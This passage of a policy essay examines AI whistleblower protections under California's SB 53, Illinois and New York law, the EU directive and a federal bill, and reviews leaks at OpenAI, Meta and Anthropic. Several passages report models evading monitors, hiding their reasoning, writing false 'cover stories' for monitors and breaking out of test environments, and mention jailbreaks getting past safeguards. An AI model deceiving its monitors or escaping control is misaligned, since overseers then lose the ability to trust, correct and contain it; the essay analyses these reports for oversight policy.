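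The simple formula assumes that employees decide independently, but their decisions tend to coincide because they talk to each other, read the same memos and fear the same managers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a recent dismissal has frightened everyone into silence, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a warning from 1,000 people falls from near certainty to about 50%, and the chance from 50 people falls to about 32%. A large staff is therefore a weaker safeguard than the formula suggests. Wrongful disclosures are also less likely than the formula implies if people's mistakes tend to coincide.

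Automation could shrink the group of people able to warn of a danger, even if no one intends to suppress warnings. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that work on AI. If 50 people supervise what 1,000 used to do, only those 50 may be in a position to notice a danger. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider non-public whistleblower programmes as a way for countries to check each other's compliance with AI rules. They find such programmes simple and ready to use, but warn that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those people are. An automated project needs fewer accomplices, so its leaders can choose the most loyal people.

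### Trust between colleagues

Leaks can also make a company worse at handling its own problems. If members of a safety team expect their messages to appear in the press, they may stop writing down their doubts and invite fewer people to meetings. An engineer who would have written that a monitor missed eleven attempts to evade it may write only that the team should talk about the monitor. The next team then cannot learn from the failure, and an auditor will find very little in the records.

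Anthropic's roadmap is an example of what a company might stop sharing with its staff. The public version omits details that could help attackers, but all full-time employees can read the whole document. If one of them leaked it, managers would have a good reason to show the next version to fewer people. Employees who could have noticed that the company wasn't following its plans would then no longer see those plans.

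However, measures against leaks can do the same damage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who favoured strong security did not generally dispute that it has serious drawbacks, including less collaboration and a worse organizational culture. An engineer who knows that software analyses her messages also has a reason to write less. The argument from trust therefore also counts against the most intrusive ways of preventing leaks.

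### Do controls on weights have to cover conduct?

Some of the best protections for weights barely restrict information about conduct. An engineer can use a model through an interface that prevents copying the weights, watch the model evade a monitor, and report what she saw. A limit on outgoing data that would stop terabytes of weights would let a two-page incident report through. The proposal to cut access to the low tens applies to people who can reach the weights, not to everyone who may know how the model behaves. A company could let 30 people reach the weights and 1,000 read its incident reports, which would reduce the risk of losing the weights while leaving many people able to give a warning.

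Secrets about methods are harder to separate from information about a company's conduct, because protecting them involves monitoring what employees write and say. Software that searches employees' messages for a training recipe could also find a complaint to a reporter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count any insider who passes a method to an unauthorized party as a threat, whatever the motive, but they would apply their controls only to techniques that the company considers sensitive. From the second security level up, their measures also include whistleblower protection, so that staff can report security concerns and abuses by insiders without reprisal. This protection is narrow and would not obviously cover reports of a broken promise about safety testing, but it reflects a company's need for staff to speak up to keep it secure.

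Security policies also treat executives as possible thieves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's earlier policy, which listed "internal employees" among the attackers that its weight security should withstand. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A rule that stops a chief executive from copying the weights protects the public from that executive. This reasoning does not justify a rule that lets the same executive conceal a safety failure, because such a rule leaves the public more exposed to the executive.

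A company could put the details of its safeguards, which need protection, in a restricted annex and let the rest of an incident report circulate. Someone would have to decide what belongs in the annex for every report, and managers who did this themselves could move embarrassing passages there too.

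## The case for replacing leaks with authorized channels

An official outside the company could read the whole incident report, including the annex, and judge whether managers had hidden anything there. People who want to replace leaks with authorized channels argue more generally that oversight needs information to reach someone who can act on it, which seldom requires publishing it. If an engineer tells a state attorney general that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks, the attorney general can question the company and alert other agencies without thieves or rival states learning of it. The engineer keeps her job because the law forbids the company to punish her.

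People who want authorized channels to replace leaks can accept most of the case for leaks. They reject only the claim that the public must depend on leaks, because legislators could create the reliable channel that is missing.

The argument is strongest when the official who receives a report can fix the problem, and weaker when the law needs to change, because that usually takes public pressure. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes the calls for new rules that followed, some from lawmakers who do not often engage forcefully in AI debates. A confidential letter to an agency would probably not have had that effect. Publication may also be necessary if officials ignore a report or the company has misled the public.

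### What a good channel would need

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* treats whistleblower laws as a way for governments to gather information with few resources. A government that cannot inspect every AI company can still protect the people who know what is happening inside, and companies need only refrain from punishing them.

The institute wants governments to set up a hotline or office for reports about AI, ideally within an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI, such as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. If the law protected only reports made to that office, companies would have less reason to fear that whistleblowers would expose their trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold (2025), two of the institute's researchers, add in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that without clear procedures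 a warning might never reach anyone who can use it.

The institute would protect any good-faith report of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Its example is a company that releases a model despite tests showing that a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around the safeguards) gets the model to give extremely effective help with making bioweapons. The institute would also protect contractors, outside testers and unpaid advisers, who may see the same dangers employees do.

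These protections do not help if a company can cancel them with a broad confidentiality agreement, so the institute wants laws that make such waivers unenforceable. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against whistleblowers, but employees cannot know in advance whether a court will do so in their case.

The institute does not want to protect every disclosure. A law that did would let a company obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one engineer with access to them. Protecting only confidential reports removes most of that danger but leaves anyone who goes to a reporter unprotected.

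The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, supports much of this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it from a group of experts after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. The experts suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of serious risks even when no law has been broken, and make clear how to report safely.

### California

The California Legislature passed SB 53 three months later. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", a group that might include a company's dangerous-capability testers but not most of its engineers. Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

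Such an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do this in one of three ways:

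- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The early draft the institute reviewed set the threshold at 100 people but protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. The final law covers somewhat smaller disasters and far fewer potential whistleblowers. But it closed a gap the institute had pointed out by banning contracts that prevent protected reports. The draft had banned only rules, regulations and policies that did so.

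If a company fires a tester a week after she writes to the attorney general, she has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the way it treated her would make her colleagues afraid to speak up.

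The attorney general's office comes close to being the secure recipient the institute wants. Employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the attorney general can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the office must also publish an anonymized annual summary. But employees report through a general whistleblower hotline, and the law doesn't require the people who answer it to understand AI.

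Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone accused in the report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the internal channel and the requirement to tell staff about their rights.

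Employees outside the risk teams have to rely on an older statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It protects anyone who reports a violation of law to the government or within the company, but it does not cover reports of dangers that are legal.

### Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it. Its whistleblower section nearly copies California's but adds Illinois's emergency management agency as a recipient of reports. Both states require an anonymous internal channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an improvement on California's law.

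Illinois employees already had broader protection under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which covers any employee who reports, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. The danger does not have to threaten 50 people or come from a particular kind of weapon. The employee can report it to a government agency, a supervisor, a company officer or a board member.

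A dismissed employee would also have to sue under the older Whistleblower Act, because SB 315 gives employees no right to sue and does not include retaliation in its list of finable offences. SB 315 adds a sentence to the older act forbidding retaliation against anyone who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. Unlike the provisions on dangers, this sentence does not specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it could protect an employee who tells a newspaper that their company broke the law, though no court has ruled on this yet.

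SB 315 also has a drafting error. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court might correct the error, but employees who need confidentiality should not have to depend on that.

New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law still protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger. As in Illinois, the general employment law covers more dangers than California's AI law does.

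### Incidents that companies must report themselves

These state laws also require companies to report *critical safety incidents*, so that officials do not have to wait for an employee to come forward. California allows 15 days from discovery, while Illinois allows 72 hours from when the company has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

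The definition leaves out many near misses. If a model escapes its developer's control but injures nobody, the company generally has to report it only if the model deceived the company to get around its controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An employee may be the only source of information about other near misses. Even when a company reports an incident, the public will not see the report itself, because both states exempt it from their public records laws.

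### The European Union and the federal bill

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers far more people than SB 53: employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Whistleblowers can report to the company, a national authority or the European AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted online tool that lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions.

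The directive can also protect disclosures to the press. A person may go public if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent or manifest danger, that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation. However, the directive covers only breaches of EU law and conduct that defeats the purpose of that law. An employee in San Francisco would also struggle to use it against an American employer.

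In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and six colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) finds that the bill meets almost all of the paper's criteria. The bill would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers even if the company had broken no law, and it would void any contract that waived this protection. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal model weights or method secrets. If Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI is accurate, his memo to the board about weak security is the kind of report the bill is meant to protect.

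| | California: SB 53 | Illinois: SB 315 and Whistleblower Act | New York: RAISE Act and Labor Law | EU: Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | SB 315 starts January 1, 2027; the older act is in force | RAISE Act starts January 1, 2027; the Labor Law is in force | In force | A bill |
| Who has protection | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | The same group under SB 315; all employees under the older act | Nobody under the RAISE Act; current and former employees under the Labor Law | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors | Current and former employees |
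| Which disclosures | Violations of SB 53; dangers from catastrophic risks | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of EU law, or conduct that defeats its purpose | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers; security weaknesses |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members | Supervisors, public bodies | The company, national authorities, the AI Office; the public under conditions | Government officials, people in the company |
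| Does a lawful danger count? | Only if catastrophic | Yes | Yes | Generally not | Yes |
| Does it override confidentiality agreements? | Yes, for protected reports | Yes, for employees who handle these risks | No express rule | Yes, if the disclosure seemed necessary to reveal the breach | Yes |
| What follows retaliation | Court orders and legal fees, besides other state remedies | Reinstatement, back pay and damages under the older act | Reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees under the Labor Law | Compensation under national law | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

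### An engineer with a lawful danger to report

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on making models run faster. She discovers that a new model, after a few minutes of clever prompting, will help a hacker take over the controls of small-town water plants. The company's testers estimate that an attack could make 30 people seriously ill and cost $200 million. Managers plan to release the model with a filter that she can easily get around. Assume that the release would violate no American law and none of the company's published safety rules.

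SB 53 does not protect her. She is not responsible for managing safety risks, the expected harm is too small, and a human hacker would be directing the attack. Section 1102.5 does not help either, because she has no violation to report. The company could fire her for warning the attorney general, or even for complaining to her own manager, and she would have to hope that a court found the dismissal contrary to public policy.

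SB 53 would protect a risk tester at a frontier AI company if she reported to the attorney general, a federal authority or her manager that a model could by itself carry out an attack that would injure 60 people. It would not protect her for telling a reporter or an outside evaluator.

She would be much better protected in the company's Chicago office. Even with the original facts, she could take her concern to a government agency, her supervisor or a board member, though she would still have no protection if she told a reporter about a lawful danger. The Illinois Whistleblower Act also covers reports to a supervisor at an organization that has a contract with the employer, provided that this supervisor tells the employer about the disclosure. She might therefore be protected if she told a manager at a firm the company had hired to test its models, but not if she told an independent researcher.

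New York law would protect her if she told her supervisor or a public body, but not if she told a reporter or an evaluator. The federal bill would protect her anywhere in the country if she reported the danger internally or to an appropriate government official. Bullock and Arnold point out that it would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

In Paris, the first question would be whether the release was legal. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, and releasing this model with such a weak filter might break that rule. If she had reasonable grounds to think it did, she could report it through the AI Office's tool, and could go to a reporter if the authorities did nothing or the danger was imminent. A private conversation with an independent evaluator fits neither route well, because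 the evaluator is not an authority and the conversation makes nothing public. If the release broke no EU rule, she would have to rely on the weaker and less predictable protection that the European Court of Human Rights gave Raphaël Halet.

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who privately warns an independent evaluator. This gap is serious because OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a similar disclosure. An evaluator may also understand a technical warning much better than the staff of a state hotline.

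Even where the engineer may report a lawful danger, the federal trade secret immunity would not cover her, because she suspects no violation of law. She can describe what the model does to the water plants and how easily the filter fails, but attaching the training recipe would carry more legal risk.

### Protection that depends on a company's promises

Legislators could try to cover dangers that break no law by protecting employees who report that their company has broken its own safety policy. The draft of the California Report seemed to suggest limiting protection to such reports, and Bullock and Arnold objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

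Suppose two companies each release a new model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and only one of them had promised not to. An employee of that company can report the broken promise, but an employee of the other has no protected report to make. The first company's lawyers then have a good reason to recommend vaguer promises next time.

This is a convincing objection to a law that protects only reports of broken policies. The solution is to protect reports of the danger itself, as Illinois does for all employees and federal law does for government employees and railway workers. Both employees could then report the pathogen risk.

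Under SB 53 and SB 315, company policy still partly determines what staff can report. California penalizes large developers that do not follow their own published safety frameworks, and Illinois will do so from 2028, so a developer's risk staff may report a breach of the framework as a violation of law. A company that promises fewer tests gives its staff fewer breaches to report. But it cannot leave the framework blank, because the laws specify the topics it must address, and its staff can report a catastrophic danger whatever the framework contains. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to promise little about procedures, such as testing, where a failure would not yet amount to a specific danger.

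Those failures are important because a test based only on danger can exclude early warnings. Bullock and Arnold expect that the federal bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. A researcher who fears that a new training method will make later models deceptive may not yet be able to identify a specific danger, but she may find it much easier to prove that the company broke a promise to test the method. A good law would therefore protect reports of both serious danger and broken safety promises, even though this gives companies a small reason to promise less.

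### The Senate negotiations

Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by early December 2026. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes lawmakers already looking to the new Congress in January, when supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

A broader Senate bill had seemed more promising in September. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was negotiating it with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that negotiators were debating whether AI companies should have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would let the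 government block the release of models it judged unsafe, let companies challenge those decisions in federal court, and override state AI laws.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress. The senators had still not published a bill by early December.

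The terms that reporters described do not include whistleblower protection. The senators could have added it later, but they were under little pressure to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups sent Senate leaders their minimum demands on September 16, including binding safety standards and independent audits. They listed whistleblower protections separately, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

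The plan to preempt state AI laws could affect whistleblowers even if the bill never mentions them, because California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has also drafted a bill with Lori Trahan that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Careful wording could preserve employment protections, but if a broad version passed without the whistleblower bill, risk testers in California could lose their right to report a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken, with no federal right to replace it.

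## What the public has learned from leaks

People who argue that leaks are a necessary check assume that leaks tell the public important things it would not otherwise have learned. Seven disclosures between November 2023 and November 2026 allow a rough test of that assumption. Four were mainly about how a company had behaved, and three about what its models could do. How much each one added depends on what the company had already admitted and whether the facts would have come out anyway.

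### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, quit in May 2024, Leike's first public statement was "I resigned." In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Vox reporter Piper (2024) offered a reason why people leaving OpenAI said so little. Piper had seen an exit agreement that forbade former employees to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

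OpenAI had not announced these terms, though one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had confirmed that he gave up his shares to leave without signing. The day after the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

Former employees then gave Vox more documents. Some of them, which Altman had signed in April 2023, let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its sole discretion. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read every clause. Other documents showed that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign. When one of them refused and consulted a lawyer, the company told him he would be shut out of future share sales. OpenAI could therefore make someone's equity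 almost useless while truthfully saying it had never taken any back.

On May 23, six days after Piper's first article, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from disparaging them.

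Some of this would probably have come out anyway. Kokotajlo was already talking, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had noticed the provision about a month earlier. But OpenAI could have corrected the provision quietly, and it had no reason to publish documents that undercut its chief executive's apology.

### The break-in at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and appeared to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

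The public learned of the break-in at OpenAI in July 2024, after two people described it anonymously to the New York Times. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) carries the full article. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had not previously reported the breach publicly, and neither of the OpenAI representatives the Times quoted denied it. Leopold Aschenbrenner had written a memo to the board about weak security after the break-in, but OpenAI's spokesperson said that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation."

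The article reported that someone had stolen secrets about OpenAI's methods, but it did not describe those methods. Readers could judge whether OpenAI had been right to keep quiet about the theft, and rivals learned nothing about how to build a model.

The article about the break-in led to no obvious changes at OpenAI. The company had already set up a safety and security committee, whose members included a former head of the National Security Agency, before the article appeared. OpenAI had no evident plan to reveal the break-in, but its employees had known for more than a year and Aschenbrenner had alluded to it on a podcast, so another insider might well have leaked it to a reporter eventually.

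### Safety tests in days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days to examine o3, a newer model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, who said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Some sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors.

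A shorter test can be as good as a longer one, since software can now do in hours some of what testers once did by hand. The sources' statement that the tests had become less thorough therefore matters more than the number of days, but it is harder for readers to check.

METR, an outside organization that evaluates models for OpenAI, partly confirmed the leak within days. It said publicly that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance out of the model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR was concerned about the limited time for testing both o3 and a related model, o4-mini. The public would therefore have learned something about rushed testing without the leak, but METR could describe only its own work, not what OpenAI's staff and other testers experienced.

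OpenAI published a revised safety framework the same month. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revision is poor evidence that the leak made OpenAI more careful, because this change narrowed the framework and a company is unlikely to rewrite such a document in a few days.

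### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters published details of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters article, reports that the rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also let a chatbot write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Reuters did not say who had supplied the document, but Meta confirmed that it was genuine.

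Officials knew about some of the behaviour before the leak. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and in May the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) had sent Meta a letter in which the attorneys general's offices of 28 states complained about sexually explicit content reaching children. But a chatbot that flirts with a child might be malfunctioning. The leaked document showed that people at Meta had written down that such conversations were acceptable. A Meta spokesperson called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which is difficult to reconcile with the list of people who had approved them.

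Meta removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them and before the article appeared. It did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it refused to share the new version, so outsiders could not check how much had changed.

The day after publication, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and version of the rules, along with incident reports and records of who had approved or changed the rules. His letter listed the document by title as its first item, and no senator would have known to ask for it before the leak. Later that month the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published a letter in which the attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions warned Meta and other AI companies that they would use all their powers to protect children. In September the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, asked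 Meta, OpenAI and five other companies how they tested their chatbots and limited children's use of them.

The leak was only one cause of all this. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* reports that Meta changed how it trained its chatbots in response to several investigations, including a Washington Post report that the chatbots had coached teenagers' accounts through suicide. OpenAI, whose rules had not leaked, also announced new parental controls around this time (Fortune, 2025). But Meta's rules themselves would probably not have become public without a leak, a lawsuit or a subpoena.

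### Q*

Leaks about capabilities have a weaker record. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman for not being candid with it, and he returned as chief executive within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) then cited two people who said several researchers had written to the board beforehand about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was a model called Q*, which could solve simple mathematics problems. Reuters could not see the letter, which the sources described as only one of the board's grievances.

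Another source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* reports that Altman later called the Q\* story "an unfortunate leak", which suggests the project was real. In the same interview, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said the week's events had nothing to do with AI safety.

Later evidence also suggests that Q* was not the reason for the firing. Fortune (2024) reported that a law firm that investigated the firing found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, but nothing that required his removal. In 2026, The Verge's coverage of a trial over OpenAI described accounts in which Murati gave Sutskever screenshots and allegations of mismanagement, and Sutskever took his concerns to the board in a 52-page memo.

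The public learned from the leak that OpenAI had a promising research project, though OpenAI would very likely have announced the results once it had a product to sell. The leak probably misled many people about why the board fired Altman, and it gave them no way to judge the danger. Solving school mathematics is a modest achievement, and without test results or the letter, readers couldn't tell what had alarmed the researchers.

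### Claude Mythos

Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos early, in March 2026. Its blog system made every uploaded file public unless someone chose to keep it private, and the company had apparently forgotten to do so for some files (Fortune, 2026). Two security researchers separately found the material, which included nearly 3,000 unpublished items, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic closed off access after Fortune told it of the problem, and blamed "human error."

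The leak was probably the result of carelessness rather than a publicity plan, although the material included flattering claims about a new product. Most of the other files were unused images and logos, one had a title that mentioned an employee's parental leave, and another gave details of a private retreat for European chief executives. Days later, Anthropic also accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, as Fortune (2026) reported.

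The most important file was a draft blog post that described Mythos as the most powerful model Anthropic had built and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities." The draft warned that models like it would soon exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and laid out a plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic had said nothing publicly about the model, though some customers were already testing it. When Fortune asked, the company confirmed that the model was a "step change."

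The leaked draft gave the public accurate, well-documented information about a dangerous capability, but only a little earlier than they would otherwise have had it. The draft already had headings and a publication date, and Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organizations the following month, much as the draft had proposed.

### The unreleased models of November 2026

Most of what Axios reported on November 24, 2026 about the power of unreleased models was already public. In August, Anthropic had described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no plans to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI officially slowed the release of its Astra model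 that month because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that Astra had reached that threshold. As Mills points out, an Anthropic mathematician had also used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the public could already know without a leak that the companies had stronger models than they sold.

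The new information was about what happened inside the companies. Many employees no longer believed that their strongest models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning completely, or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. A model's ability to deceive its monitors is difficult to separate from the company's conduct, because it matters most if the company keeps using the model.

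It is too early to know what the article will change, but in its reply Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Some of the test results might have come out officially anyway, since AI companies often publish a safety report when they release a model. But a company that keeps a model for internal use has no release to prompt one. Anthropic chose to describe Model 2, but a less forthcoming company might not have.

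### A resignation that disclosed no secrets

Jacob Coxon apparently leaked nothing, but he reached far more people than most leakers do. On September 8, 2026, he resigned from Anthropic in a post on the social network X that accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives." The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

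Press reports of Coxon's post and his interview with Axios contain nothing that looks confidential. They mention no unreleased model, secret test result or broken promise. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon also cited recent incidents in which models had attacked outside computer systems, but OpenAI and Anthropic had announced those themselves over the summer, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

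Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," according to Fortune (2026). The public learned a good deal about what insiders believed from these statements, which revealed nothing the researchers had promised to keep secret.

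*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session. But one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no urgency. The House had only four more days in session before the election.

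Earlier warnings had achieved much less. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that a round of warnings from AI insiders in February 2026 "hardly registers in the White House and Congress." Coxon may have been more persuasive because he gave up his equity, but circumstances had also changed. Models had broken out of their test environments over the summer, including in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI was now asking for mandatory national safety requirements, as Reuters reported that week.

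Coxon still owned OpenAI shares when he accused the company of irresponsibility. Under the exit terms that OpenAI used until Vox exposed them in 2024, a former employee could have lost their shares for making such an accusation. That leak probably reduced the financial risk for later insiders of speaking openly instead of leaking.

### Counting the cases

| Case | What came out | Route | Already public | What followed | Would it have come out anyway? |
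|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*, November 2023 | A research project and a disputed letter to the board | Leak by unnamed sources | Altman's firing, but not the project | No clear change | The project, probably; the letter, if it existed, perhaps not |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | A lifelong ban on criticism and threats to vested equity | Leak of company documents | One former employee's account | OpenAI dropped the terms within a week | The basic terms, probably; the signed documents, probably not |
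| The break-in at OpenAI, July 2024 | The theft of technical details from staff messages | Leak by two unnamed sources | A hint on a podcast | No clear change | Probably only through another leak |
| OpenAI's safety testing, April 2025 | A cut from months to days | Leak by eight unnamed sources | No announced cut | No clear change | In part, through METR |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Written permission for romantic talk with children | An internal document, probably leaked | Reports of the chatbots' behaviour | Meta removed passages; a Senate investigation | Probably only through a lawsuit or subpoena |
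| Claude Mythos, March 2026 | A new model's hacking ability and release plan | Accidental exposure | Nothing official | Anthropic confirmed the model | Yes, within weeks |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Staff fears and failures to contain models in tests | Leak by more than two dozen sources | The existence and some abilities of stronger models | Too early to tell | The models' existence, yes; the rest, perhaps not |
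| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | An insider's opinion of the risks | Public statement, not a leak | Similar warnings and the summer's incidents | Dozens of members of Congress called for action | Does not apply |

Leaving out Coxon and sorting the other seven by their main subject gives the following count.

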